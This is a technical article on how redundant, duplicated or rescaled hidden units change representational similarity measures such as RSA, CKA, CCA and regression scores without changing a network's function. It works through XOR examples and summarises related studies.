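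The formula is the same for other activation functions, except that all the αⱼ equal 1 if the function does not allow positive scaling. Theiss and colleagues prove a stronger result for even functions, odd functions such as tanh, and functions such as ELU that have neither a linear odd part nor a constant even part. For these functions, every feature of an irreducible network also appears, up to a non-zero factor, in every other network in its orbit. This result does not extend to networks that compute the same function but are in different orbits. For example, the single hard tanh unit with readout weight 2 and feature hardtanh(x/2) is equivalent to a pair of units that contains no such feature.

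### Splitting the RSM into essential and auxiliary parts

Each unit adds its feature, multiplied by itself, to the RSM. Scaling a feature by α therefore multiplies its term by α², and the terms of identical copies add up. Combining the terms that come from the same row of F or U gives

HᵀH = Σ γᵢ fᵢfᵢᵀ + Σ γ′ₖ uₖuₖᵀ

where fᵢ is the i-th row of F and uₖ is the k-th row of U, both set upright as columns. The weights γᵢ and γ′ₖ are the sums of α² over all the units that carry that feature. Theiss and colleagues call the first sum the essential part of the RSM and the second the auxiliary part. In the example with four idle copies, the two essential weights are 1 and 3 and the auxiliary weight is 4. A single idle unit with its incoming weights and bias doubled would also have a weight of 4, because 2² = 4.

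Positive scaling can adjust each feature separately in a ReLU network, so the weights in this formula can take any positive values without a change of width. In a tanh network, each weight is the number of copies of a feature, so a feature's weight can increase only if more units compute it.

The essential part can also differ between networks that compute the same function. Its weights can change, and for ReLU so can the choice between the two possible features of each class. All networks in an orbit have the same summed rescaled readouts β_q, but the formula for the RSM doesn't include them.

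In the abstract of an earlier version for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Theiss and colleagues called the auxiliary part "symmetry-induced noise". The term makes sense if noise means variation unrelated to the function, but this variation isn't random. An idle unit responds the same way every time the network receives the same input. Random noise in a brain recording differs between repetitions, so averaging over them reduces it. Averaging would not reduce an auxiliary feature, and a check for consistency across repetitions would make the feature look reliable.

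An auxiliary feature can also increase the distance between a layer's responses to two inputs, but never reduce it. If the feature's values at those inputs are p and q, it adds (p − q)² to the squared distance, so the distance stays the same only when p = q.

### Six solutions to XOR

The XOR network came from 1,000 training runs by Theiss and colleagues. They drew the initial weights and biases at random between −1/√2 and 1/√2, then trained each network on all four inputs for ten million steps with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. They counted the 296 runs with a final loss below 10⁻¹² as successful. They described each unit in these networks by its rescaled readout weight and the line where it bends, then grouped similar networks, ignoring the order of the units and how each unit divided its scale between incoming and readout weights.

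This gave six types in two families. Networks in one family depend on the input only through u, and those in the other only through v. The table shows the idealised version of each type, with the off-diagonal RSM entries in the same order as before.

| Idealised function | Successful runs | Off-diagonal RSM entries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ReLU(u) − ReLU(u + √2) + 1/√2 | 32 | 0, 4, 2, 0, 0, 4 |
| ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u) − 1/√2 | 83 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
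| 2 ReLU(−u) − ReLU(−u + √2) + 1/√2 | 25 | 4, 0, 2, 0, 4, 0 |
| ReLU(v + √2) − 2 ReLU(v) − 1/√2 | 34 | 0, 0, 0, 2, 4, 4 |
| −ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v) + 1/√2 | 88 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| ReLU(−v + √2) − 2 ReLU(−v) − 1/√2 | 34 | 4, 4, 0, 2, 0, 0 |

All six functions give the same outputs on the four XOR inputs, but they differ on other inputs. The trained networks don't match these functions exactly. For instance, 19 of the 592 hidden units bend at an unusual distance from the origin. Theiss and colleagues note that other training settings might produce other types.

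The geometries already vary widely among these six types. Two types from different families have a correlation of −1/29 (about −0.03) whenever it is defined. Types from the same family can be even less alike, since the first and third rows of the table have a correlation of −19/29 (about −0.66). The two types with only zeros off the diagonal, which account for 171 of the 296 successful runs, have no defined correlation with any type, because a correlation requires variation in both lists.

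All of this variation arises because the networks solve the same task with different functions, not because they have redundant features. Each of the six functions needs two hidden units, so neither unit in the idealised networks is redundant. To see what redundancy does, we have to keep the function fixed and add a unit by hand.

### How an idle unit changes the comparison

Suppose a researcher compares the original XOR network (first row of the table) with a reference network from the other family (fourth row), whose units are ReLU(v + √2) and ReLU(v).

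The two lists of off-diagonal entries are 0, 4, 2, 0, 0, 4 and 0, 0, 0, 2, 4, 4. Both have a mean of 5/3. The squares in each list add up to 36, and subtracting 6 × (5/3)² = 50/3 leaves 58/3. Multiplying the lists entry by entry gives only one non-zero product, 4 × 4 = 16, and the same subtraction leaves −2/3. The Pearson correlation is −2/3 divided by 58/3, or −1/29, so the two geometries are almost unrelated by this measure.

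Suppose we now add the unit ReLU(v + √2) to the original network, with a readout weight of zero. Its activities at the four inputs are 0, √2, √2 and 2√2. Multiplying these in pairs gives 0, 0, 0, 2, 4 and 4, the same list as the reference network's. The other reference unit, ReLU(v), is active at only one input, so it contributes nothing off the diagonal.

If the new feature has weight t in the RSM, the correlation with the reference is

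r(t) = (t − 1/29) / √(1 − 2t/29 + t²)

| Idle units added to the original network | t | Off-diagonal entries | Correlation with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0, 4, 2, 0, 0, 4 | −0.034 |
| one | 1 | 0, 4, 2, 2, 4, 8 | 0.695 |
| four, or one scaled by 2 | 4 | 0, 4, 2, 8, 16, 20 | 0.970 |
| nine, or one scaled by 3 | 9 | 0, 4, 2, 18, 36, 40 | 0.994 |

A single unread unit raises the correlation from near zero to a fairly strong value, and giving the unit more weight brings the correlation arbitrarily close to 1. The modified network's output is unchanged at every input, so the function it computes is no closer to the reference's. For example, at the input (2, 2) it still outputs −1/√2, while the reference outputs −3/√2.

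The essential part of the modified network's RSM is still the original network's RSM, and its correlation with the reference is still −1/29, so the auxiliary part causes the entire increase. Theiss and colleagues demonstrate the same effect by adding an idle unit to one of their XOR solutions, duplicating it and rescaling both copies.

The effect is more extreme if the starting network is ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u) − 1/√2. Its off-diagonal entries are all zero, so its correlation with the reference is undefined. Adding one idle ReLU(v + √2) unit makes these entries identical to those of the reference, so the correlation becomes exactly 1. The correlation is 1 however weakly the idle unit responds, as long as its activity isn't zero.

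### Difficult cases for the definitions

Whether a feature is essential depends on the function at every possible input, but the RSM covers only the inputs the researcher chose. Theiss and colleagues consider a network with a single unit, ReLU(x − 2), and the inputs −1, 0 and 1. The unit computes the whole function, so its feature is essential. But its activation is zero at all three inputs, so every entry of the RSM is zero. An idle unit whose activation is zero at the chosen inputs also does not affect the RSM, although it could affect the RSM for other inputs.

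A constant unit changes the RSM but not the correlation. If the unit's activity is always 3, it adds 9 to every entry, and adding the same number to every entry doesn't change the Pearson correlation. The distances between responses also stay the same, because the unit shifts every response by the same amount. A constant unit's feature is auxiliary even when the network relies on it, for example to supply a constant that would otherwise have to come from an output bias.

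Surplus copies of an essential feature may also leave the correlation unchanged. If two copies of ReLU(u) with readout weights of 1 replace the term 2 ReLU(u) in the original XOR network, only the diagonal entry for (−1, 1) changes, rising from 10 to 12. Copying ReLU(u + √2) instead doubles all the off-diagonal entries. Neither change affects the correlation. Copies do affect it when the essential features have different off-diagonal patterns, because they then change the balance between those patterns. For example, if the output used ReLU(v + √2) as well as the two original units, splitting that unit's readout weight among four copies would raise the correlation with the reference from 0.695 to 0.970, as in the table, even though all the features are essential.

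ReLU networks pose a further problem because the units of an essential class can be active on either side of their shared boundary. The two tent networks have no redundant features, but their geometries differ. At the inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the first network's RSM has only three non-zero entries above the diagonal: 2 for the pair (0, 1), 3 for (0, 2) and 8 for (1, 2). In the second network's RSM, these values belong to the mirror-image pairs, such as 8 for (−2, −1). The correlation between the two RSMs, taken over the ten entries above the diagonal, is about −0.28. Removing all redundant features therefore doesn't guarantee a unique RSM, even among the narrowest networks that compute a function.

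A network can also use both features of a class. In ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u) − 1/√2, both hidden units bend along the line u = 0, and together they compute |u|. Neither unit is redundant, because a single ReLU unit cannot compute |u|.

An auxiliary unit can still be necessary. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) needs both units to compute f(x) = x, but it has no essential classes, so its entire RSM is auxiliary. Theiss and colleagues define essential classes by the nonlinear part of the function, while auxiliary units may supply a line or a constant. An auxiliary feature is redundant in the ordinary sense only if the network could compute the same function without it, perhaps after adjusting or removing other units. The idle unit in the XOR example is redundant in this sense.

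### Dead units and superposition

A ReLU unit is dead if it is inactive on every input in a dataset. On those inputs, a dead unit contributes nothing to the output or the RSM, whatever its readout weight. An idle unit such as ReLU(v + √2) in the XOR example is active and changes the RSM, but it doesn't affect the output because its readout weight is zero. A search for units that never respond would therefore miss it.

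Redundancy is also different from superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. Here a feature is a direction that stands for a concept, not the activity of one unit. Suppose a layer has two linear units and must represent three concepts, only one of which is present at a time. It could respond to them with the activities (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), which point in three evenly spaced directions. The next layer detects a concept by taking the inner product of the response with that concept's direction, which gives 1 if the concept is present and −½ if one of the others is. A ReLU turns the −½ into 0, so the next layer can recover all three concepts from two units.

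In superposition, a network uses more features than it has units, whereas a redundant network has more units than its function needs. With superposition, the responses to any two of the three concepts have an inner product of −½ because three directions are packed into two dimensions. An idle unit also adds overlaps to the RSM, but these don't help the network fit more features into the layer.

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that many of a network's parameters play no part in its computation and may make its internal structure harder to see for researchers trying to reverse-engineer it. An idle unit's incoming weights are such parameters, but they determine its row of H and can therefore change the RSM.

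Redundancy and superposition can also occur in the same layer. If the two-unit layer gained an idle third unit, it would have three units for three concepts. Comparing the number of units with the number of concepts would no longer reveal the superposition, although the next layer would still recover all three concepts from the original two units.

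## How far can the geometry move while the function stays fixed?

In the XOR example, one idle unit raised the correlation between two nearly unrelated geometries from −0.03 to 0.70, and scaling the unit up brought the correlation close to 1. Whether a network can match any geometry in this way depends on its activation function and on the inputs a researcher records. Linear networks are the easiest case, because they can change their geometry without spare units.

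### Linear networks

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed networks whose hidden units pass on their weighted inputs unchanged. With an incoming weight matrix W₁ and a readout weight matrix W₂, an input x gives the hidden response W₁x and the output W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ preserves the product W₂W₁, and therefore the function, but changes the hidden response to QW₁x.

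A linear network with two hidden units can copy two input numbers, x₁ and x₂, to two outputs in more than one way. If its hidden units compute x₁ and x₂, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give perpendicular responses. The hidden units could instead compute x₁ + 3x₂ and x₂, and the readout could recover x₁ by subtracting three times the second activity from the first. The same two inputs then give the responses (1, 0) and (3, 1), which are only 18 degrees apart. With x₁ − 3x₂ in place of x₁ + 3x₂, the responses are 162 degrees apart. All three networks compute the same function with the fewest possible hidden units. A ReLU network can't mix its units like this, because each unit applies ReLU to its own input before the readout combines them.

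Changing only W₂ can also change the network's function while leaving the hidden layer's geometry the same, for example by swapping the two outputs or doubling one of them. Braun and colleagues conclude that function and representation are doubly dissociable, meaning that either can change while the other stays the same.

They also derived a formula for every pair of weight matrices that gives the lowest error on a training set. Besides the choice of Q, it covers how the hidden layer can represent input directions that vary in the data but don't matter for the task. Suppose the output should equal x₁ and ignore x₂. The hidden units could compute x₁ and 5x₂, with readout weights 1 and 0. They could also compute x₁ + x₂ and x₂, with readout weights 1 and −1, so that x₂ cancels. If the only hidden unit computed x₁ + x₂, the readout couldn't remove x₂, and the formula includes a condition that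 rules out such cases. Apart from that condition, the hidden layer only has to keep the information that the output needs.

Some networks in this set agree on the training data but differ elsewhere, because the data may never vary in certain directions. The freedom in the hidden responses does not depend on these differences. Braun and colleagues show that the hidden responses to the training inputs are just as free among the least-squares solutions, which all compute the same function at every input.

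One simulation used a task with 16 items, such as a pea, and 31 categories, such as "alive" and "plant". The weights of a network with 16 hidden units were chosen so that its responses to the items formed a picture of an elephant, and the network still solved the task. Its representational similarity matrix (RSM) had a clear structure that did not match the categories. In another simulation, small linear networks moved at random among their solutions for 100 steps. The correlations between the networks' geometries fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function.

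### Elephants in a ReLU network

Braun and colleagues then tried something similar with a ReLU network that had 1,024 hidden units. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and recorded the activity of every hidden unit on 1,024 training images. They then adjusted the weights until this square table of activities resembled a picture of two elephants, while constraining the network's predicted digit to stay the same for every image in the training set.

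Making the same predictions on a training set is a much weaker constraint than preserving the function. A network that gives the digit 3 a narrow lead over 8 makes the same prediction as one that gives 3 a huge lead, although their outputs differ. The networks can also make different predictions on new images. The elephants therefore show how freely activations can vary among ReLU networks that meet this weaker constraint, a larger group than the networks that compute one function.

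In a separate experiment, Braun and colleagues used only changes that they describe as exactly function-preserving: rescaling units, duplicating them, and adding idle units with random incoming weights. These changes could produce an RSM that no longer reflected the task, but they don't report using them to make the RSM look like an elephant.

They also changed incoming weights along directions in which the training images never vary, such as the weights from a pixel that is blank in all of them. This changes the network's function but leaves its outputs and RSM on the training images unchanged.

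### The range grows with width

Theiss and colleagues prove how far the geometry can move while the function stays exactly the same, for networks with one hidden layer and an activation function that allows positive scaling, such as ReLU. They fix a set of inputs and a reference RSM, which may come from a brain recording or another network. They ask what correlations with the reference are possible for the RSMs of networks in one symmetry orbit, and how the range of these correlations depends on width.

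Their proofs rest on one construction. Suppose a network has the RSM M, and u is any feature that a single unit could compute on the chosen inputs. With one extra unit, the network can have the RSM

λM + t uuᵀ, for any λ > 0 and t ≥ 0.

Scaling every original unit by the positive factor √λ multiplies M by λ, and an idle extra unit adds the second term. Setting λ = 1 and t = 0 gives M again, so a wider network can have every geometry that a narrower one can.

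The range therefore never shrinks as the network gets wider, and Theiss and colleagues prove that it grows with every added unit until it reaches a limit. They turn each RSM into a pattern, a list of its off-diagonal entries with their mean subtracted. A layer's pattern is the sum of its units' patterns, and the correlation between two RSMs is the cosine of the angle between their patterns.

Suppose the highest correlation at some width is s, and a wider network in the same orbit has a higher correlation. If s is zero or positive, we can start from a network whose correlation is at or very near s and add a little of one unit's pattern from the wider network. At least one of these patterns must raise the correlation, because if none did, their sum could not raise it either, and the wider network could not exceed s. Adding a weakly active idle copy of that unit therefore gives a better network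 with just one more unit. If s is negative, at least one unit in the wider network has a pattern whose own correlation exceeds s, and we can scale up an idle copy of that unit until it dominates. The same argument with the negated reference extends the lower end of the range.

The range of possible correlations can grow abruptly with width, as in the XOR network 2 ReLU(u) − ReLU(u + √2) + 1/√2. The reference is again the network with units ReLU(v + √2) and ReLU(v). At width two, every network in the orbit has a correlation of exactly −1/29, because only ReLU(u + √2) contributes off the diagonal and rescaling it doesn't alter the correlation. At width three, adding an idle ReLU(v + √2) raises the correlation close to 1, while adding an idle ReLU(c − v) instead lowers it towards −0.91 as the constant c grows. The range therefore covers most of the scale with just one extra unit, and further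 units can extend it by less than 0.01.

### The limits do not depend on the function

Theiss and colleagues proved that the limits depend only on the activation function, the inputs and the reference, so they are the same for every function the network computes. For the XOR inputs and this reference, a wide enough ReLU network that computes f(x) = x₁ can also approach either limit, 1 or about −0.91.

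Dividing the incoming weights and biases of the units that compute the function by 1,000, and multiplying their readout weights by 1,000, preserves the function but shrinks these units' contribution to the RSM by a factor of a million. Idle units can then determine nearly all of the geometry. Any network can have idle units with any incoming weights, so networks can approach the same geometries whatever function they compute. The original units still contribute a little, so a network may not reach one of these geometries exactly.

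For P inputs, P(P − 1)/2 − 1 idle units are always enough to approach the limits. A pattern has one entry for each of the P(P − 1)/2 pairs of inputs, and subtracting the mean removes one degree of freedom, so the patterns lie in a space of d = P(P − 1)/2 − 1 dimensions. By Carathéodory's theorem, any sum of patterns with positive weights in that space can be written using at most d of them.

If the reference is a network with the same activation function, the upper limit on similarity is always 1. To approach it, one can add copies of the reference's hidden units to the network, set their readout weights to zero and shrink the network's original units. A reference with 50 hidden units therefore requires only 50 copies, however many inputs the comparison includes.

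The proofs don't apply directly to tanh, because without positive scaling the original units cannot shrink. For the idle units to dominate, the network would need many copies of them.

### When any geometry is possible

Theiss and colleagues proved that a network can approach a correlation of 1 or −1 with every possible reference whenever the inputs are affinely independent. This means that no input is a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to 1, even if some weights are negative. For example, three points in a plane are affinely independent unless they lie on one line. If each input consists of N numbers, at most N + 1 inputs can be affinely independent, and N + 1 or fewer inputs chosen at random almost always are.

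If the inputs are affinely independent, one can choose a ReLU unit's weights and bias so that its activity is 1 at two chosen inputs and 0 at all others. Off the diagonal, this unit adds 1 to the entry for that pair and leaves the others unchanged. Idle units of this kind can therefore set each off-diagonal entry separately. They cannot make an entry negative, but adding the same number to all these entries leaves the correlation unchanged.

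For example, suppose a reference for three inputs has the off-diagonal entries −2, 5 and 1. Adding 2 to each gives 0, 7 and 3, so two idle units can reproduce the pattern, one with activity √7 at the second pair of inputs and the other with activity √3 at the third. For a correlation approaching −1, reversing the signs gives 2, −5 and −1, and adding 5 gives 7, 0 and 4, which also takes two units. The lowest entry can always be raised or lowered to zero, and its pair then needs no unit, so the number of units is one less than the number of pairs.

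| Inputs | Pairs | Extra units that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 45 | 44 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 4,949 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 499,499 |

The images in a 100-image comparison can realistically be affinely independent, since even a small 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image has 784 input values. If they are, a ReLU network with 4,949 extra hidden units can match or oppose any reference almost perfectly while computing exactly the same function. This number is an upper bound, and particular references may need far fewer.

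The theorem doesn't apply to the full set of 1,024 MNIST images in the elephant experiment, because at most 785 images of that size can be affinely independent. It therefore doesn't guarantee that exact changes could produce the geometry of the elephant picture.

### The choice of inputs

The four XOR inputs also fail the condition, because they lie in a plane, where at most three points can be affinely independent. Since (1, 1) = (1, −1) + (−1, 1) − (−1, −1), a unit's weighted input at one corner of the square is determined by its weighted inputs at the other three.

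Theiss and colleagues show with a simpler case that such a dependence can rule out some geometries. The inputs are −1, 0 and 1, and in the reference, −1 and 1 have an inner product of 1 while the other two pairs have 0. If a ReLU unit is active at both −1 and 1, its activity at 0 is the average of the two. The RSM entry for −1 and 1 therefore cannot exceed the average of the other two entries, so no ReLU network of any width has an RSM that correlates positively with this reference.

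Similar reasoning shows that, for XOR, no ReLU network with one hidden layer can have a positive correlation with a reference that groups the inputs by their correct answers. The reference's entries are 1 for the two pairs of opposite corners of the square, which have the same answer, and 0 for the four pairs of neighbouring corners. The result is surprising because this is arguably the geometry one would most expect from a network that has solved the task.

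To see why, suppose a unit has positive activities p and q at two opposite corners. Its weighted inputs at the other two corners also sum to p + q, so its activities there sum to at least p + q. The unit's contributions to the four neighbouring pairs then add up to at least (p + q)², which is at least 4pq. Its contribution to the opposite pair is pq, which is at most the average of those four. If the unit is inactive at either of the opposite corners, it contributes nothing to that pair. Summing over all units shows that each same-answer entry of the RSM is at most the average of the four different-answer entries, which rules out a positive correlation.

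The same inequality keeps the correlation in the earlier XOR example from falling below about −0.91. The reference entries there were 0, 0, 0, 2, 4, 4, so a correlation of −1 would require a pattern such as 4, 4, 4, 2, 0, 0. That pattern violates the inequality because the entry for (−1, −1) and (1, 1) is 4, but the average over neighbouring corners is only 2.

Without the input (1, 1), the other three corners would be affinely independent, and two extra units could approach any geometry. Adding the fourth corner makes some geometries impossible. Larger sets of inputs can therefore tighten the limits, but only if they introduce affine dependencies. Adding more images does little to tighten the limits if each image has far more pixels than there are images.

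### Possible and typical geometries

All of these theorems concern which networks exist, not how likely training is to produce them. Some of the networks in the proofs are strange, with tiny incoming weights, enormous readout weights and thousands of strongly active units that have no effect on the output. Braun and colleagues also leave aside how a network would arrive at a particular solution.

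Experiments suggest that training usually covers only a small part of the range of geometries possible for a fixed function. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that starts from a trained network and finds small weight changes that barely affect its outputs on a fixed set of inputs. The method makes one of these changes, corrects any drift in the outputs, and repeats. The changes can be random or chosen for a goal, such as making the activations less similar to the original ones.

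Huang and colleagues applied the method to a vision transformer, an image classifier with 22 million parameters. Changing its weights by only 1.3% made its activations less similar to the original's than those of an untrained transformer or any of the seven other trained models they compared. Its accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark fell by less than 1%. The method preserves the function only approximately, so this is not an example of the exact symmetries. But it shows that small changes to a trained network's weights can produce very different activations that ordinary training had not produced.

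The same paper compares random and deliberate changes in small recurrent networks on a memory task. Random changes led to networks about as different from the original as independently trained networks were. Changes chosen to increase dissimilarity produced much larger differences, although they moved the weights less. Extreme geometries therefore seem easy to reach deliberately but unlikely to arise through training or random drift. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) supports this with a different method. Penalising new networks for activity that was linearly predictable from earlier networks produced geometries that standard training had not.

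Greater width may expand the range of possible geometries but narrow the range that training typically produces. Huang and colleagues found that wider image classifiers had a larger fraction of weight directions that left their outputs almost unchanged. In earlier work, they had found that independently trained recurrent networks became more alike as their size increased. The comparison is indirect because the two results come from different kinds of network, but it is a good reason not to read the growth theorem as a prediction about training.

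Trained networks also vary more in some cases than in others. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), networks trained on the same two tasks from different random starting weights had a similarity of at least 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) found much less agreement in some layers of very wide or very deep networks. These networks contained long stretches of layers with nearly identical activations, which differed greatly between training runs. Neither result isolates the effect of redundant features, because networks from separate training runs rarely compute exactly the same function.

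## Which similarity measures register redundant features?

The correlations in the last two sections all came from representational similarity analysis (RSA), but researchers also use several other measures to compare layers. Every parameter symmetry adds, duplicates or scales features in a layer's activations, so how much redundancy can affect a measure depends on how the measure responds to these three operations. Below, A and B are two layers that receive the same inputs.

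### Measures based on inner products

RSA can register all three operations. Copying or scaling a feature changes the weight of its term in the representational similarity matrix (RSM), and adding a feature creates a new term.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts by subtracting each unit's mean activity across the inputs. If K_A and K_B are the RSMs of the centred activities, then

CKA(A, B) = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

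where ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and sums the results, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, point out that copies and scales enter CKA through the same weights as in RSA, so the two scores usually rise and fall together. They can disagree because RSA leaves out the diagonal and CKA keeps it. A unit that is active at only one input therefore affects CKA but not RSA, while a constant unit affects neither.

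Procrustes analysis rotates or reflects one layer's cloud of responses to match the other's as closely as possible, then measures the remaining mismatch. Rotations and reflections both preserve distances, so they can't undo the changes in distance that redundant features cause.

### Measures that allow any linear map

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of A's features and a weighted sum of B's features that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the score is often the average of these correlations. CCA depends only on the span of each layer's features, which is the set of weighted sums they can form. Copying or scaling a feature doesn't change the span, so neither affects CCA. An added feature usually enlarges the span.

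A variant called SVCCA first discards a layer's lowest-variance directions, keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance. This makes SVCCA sensitive to scale. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated features with equal variance. Scaling one of them by 10 gives it 100/101 of the total variance, which is just over 99%, so SVCCA discards the other one.

Linear regression predicts each unit in B from a weighted sum of A's units plus a constant. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, score the fit by the correlation between predicted and actual activity, averaged over B's units. Another common score is R², the share of variance the regression explains. Copying or rescaling units in A doesn't change either score, because the span of A's units stays the same. Copying units in B does affect the scores, because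 the average counts every unit. If B has two units and A predicts one perfectly and the other not at all, the average R² is 1/2. Adding eight copies of the predictable unit raises it to 9/10.

Adding a feature to A can lower B's score as a predictor of A, or raise A's score as a predictor of B. Suppose A and B each contain only the feature p, and A gains an idle unit with a feature q uncorrelated with p. A still predicts B perfectly, but B now predicts only half of A's units. If B had contained both p and q from the start, the idle unit would instead have raised A's score as a predictor of B from 1/2 to 1.

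Researchers often use ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared regression weights and so restores some sensitivity to copies and scale. Suppose A contains a feature f with squared length s after centring, uncorrelated with A's other features, and B also contains f. Ridge regression then predicts γs/(γs + λ) times f, where γ is the weight of f in A's RSM. With s = λ, a single copy gives an R² of 0.75 and four copies give 0.96, because the penalty is smaller when the copies share the regression weight. This sensitivity disappears as λ approaches zero.

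### Matching units and counting dimensions

Other measures compare individual units. Soft matching gives each layer a total mass of 1, divided equally among its units, and pairs the mass in A with the mass in B so as to minimise the squared distance between paired features, weighted by mass. Duplicating every unit in a layer once doesn't change the result, but duplicating only some of them does. If A has the features p and q and B has p, p and q, then p holds 1/2 of the mass in A and 2/3 in B, so at least 1/6 of the mass must pair q in A with p in B.

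Effective dimension describes a single layer, but researchers often compare it across layers. The rank, the number of linearly independent features, can change only when a feature is added. A more common choice is the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where the λs are now the variances along the layer's principal axes. For n uncorrelated features with equal variance, it is n. An idle, uncorrelated feature with t times their variance changes it to (n + t)²/(n + t²). If n is 4, an idle feature with t = 1 raises the participation ratio to 5, but one with t = 16 lowers it to about 1.5.

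| Measure | Duplicating a feature | Scaling a feature | Adding a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, CKA, Procrustes | can change it | can change it | can change it |
| CCA | no effect | no effect | can change it |
| SVCCA | can change it | can change it | can change it |
| Regression from the layer, no penalty | no effect | no effect | can only improve the fit |
| Ridge regression from the layer | small effect if the penalty is small | small effect if the penalty is small | can change it |
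| Regression to the layer, averaged over units | can change it | no effect without a penalty | can change it |
| Soft matching | can change it | can change it | can change it |
| Rank | no effect | no effect | can raise it by 1 |
| Participation ratio | can change it | can change it | can change it |

The next table shows how large these effects can be in the XOR network. It compares the network 2 ReLU(u) − ReLU(u + √2) + 1/√2, first alone and then with idle copies of ReLU(v + √2) added, with the same reference as before, whose units are ReLU(v + √2) and ReLU(v). All rows except RSA use centred activities.

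| Score | No idle unit | One idle unit | Four idle copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | −0.03 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| CKA | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Average canonical correlation | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| R², predicting the reference from the network | 0.17 | 1 | 1 |
| R², predicting the network from the reference | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Soft-matching distance | 5.5 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Participation ratio of the network | 1.15 | 2.14 | 1.64 |

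Without the idle unit, the two canonical correlations are 1 and 0, so CCA finds exactly the one direction that the two layers share. This direction has one value when the inputs have the same sign and another when their signs differ, so it gives the answer to the XOR task. Both layers must contain it because each readout computes the answer as a weighted sum of features.

A single idle unit then gives the layers a CCA similarity of 1. The network now has three independent features, which, after centring, can reproduce any pattern on four inputs. This is why researchers usually fit a regression on some inputs and test it on others. Wu and colleagues use five-fold cross-validation for the measures that require fitting.

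### Random walks through equivalent networks

Braun and colleagues compared regression and RSA on small linear networks whose weights moved at random while the networks kept solving their task. Each network had six input units, 16 hidden units and two output units, and had to map four random inputs to random targets. They studied three types of solution. Least-squares solutions allow the hidden layer to represent input directions that the task doesn't need. The other two types, which minimise either the total squared weights or the total squared activations and readout weights, exclude those directions from the hidden responses.

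They then used ridge regression to predict one network's hidden activity from another's, averaging over ten random walks. Pairs that computed the same function had only slightly higher R² scores than pairs that computed different functions, and the type of solution affected the scores more. When the functions differed, the least-squares networks were the best predictors and the networks with the smallest weights were the worst. When the functions matched, the lowest scores came from predicting a least-squares network from either of the other types.

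Braun and colleagues explain this by rank. A layer that keeps the irrelevant directions can predict one that has dropped them, but not the other way round. The small number of inputs probably exaggerated the effect. The reported R² is for the same inputs used in the fit, and a layer with four linearly independent responses to four inputs can fit any target exactly, apart from the ridge penalty. More data wouldn't remove the problem, though, because a linear layer that keeps every direction in which the inputs vary determines the whole input. It can therefore predict any other linear layer, whatever the two networks compute.

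RSA scores fluctuated during the walks only when the comparison included a least-squares network. Scores between the two minimum-norm types stayed constant because each type has only one possible RSM for a given task. These RSMs differed between the two types, so their RSA score was less than perfect even when they computed the same function.

### Rescaled image classifiers

Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, tested the effect of scaling alone on three large image classifiers (ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet). He multiplied each unit's activity by a random factor between 0 and 2 and adjusted the other weights to compensate, so the function stayed exactly the same. He made 50 rescaled versions of each classifier and compared their last hidden layer with the original's on 25,000 ImageNet images.

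| Measure | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet | Identical layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA, corrected for sampling bias | 0.908 | 0.902 | 0.935 | 1 |
| RSA, using rank correlation | 0.841 | 0.908 | 0.958 | 1 |
| Distance correlation | 0.908 | 0.954 | 0.970 | 1 |
| Bures similarity | 0.920 | 0.925 | 0.956 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance, as a share of its maximum | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0 |

Distance correlation and Bures similarity are also unchanged by rotations and uniform scaling. Every measure of hidden activity registered a difference between the layers. Soft matching also registered the change, though its distance was only about 1% of the maximum that Armenta used for Procrustes. Armenta did not run CCA, which is exactly invariant to this kind of rescaling.

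The scores are still high compared with those of other pairs. CKA was between 0.36 and 0.54 for two networks with different architectures, and at most 0.06 for a trained network and an untrained one. So one could easily use CKA to identify a rescaled copy as the closest match.

A rough calculation suggests why the effect was moderate. If all the units were uncorrelated and equally variable, rescaling them by random factors between 0 and 2 would give a CKA of about (4/3)/√(16/5) = 0.75. Real units are correlated, so some of the rescaling averages out. A wider range of factors would lower the scores further, as Armenta notes. The experiment also left out duplicated and added features, so it doesn't measure how much redundancy could change these scores.

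### Perfect prediction with a CKA near zero

Yamins and Nayebi prove that copies alone can reduce CKA almost to zero. Take a function that uses two features, uncorrelated and with equal variance. One network has M copies of one feature and a single copy of the other, and a second network has these numbers reversed. Each network splits its readout weights among the copies, so both compute the same function. Their CKA is

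2M / (M² + 1)

which is 0.20 for M = 10 and 0.02 for M = 100. Linear regression still predicts each layer perfectly from the other, since both have the same span. They describe this as a result about ridge regression, but their argument allows any linear map, so it applies when the penalty is negligible.

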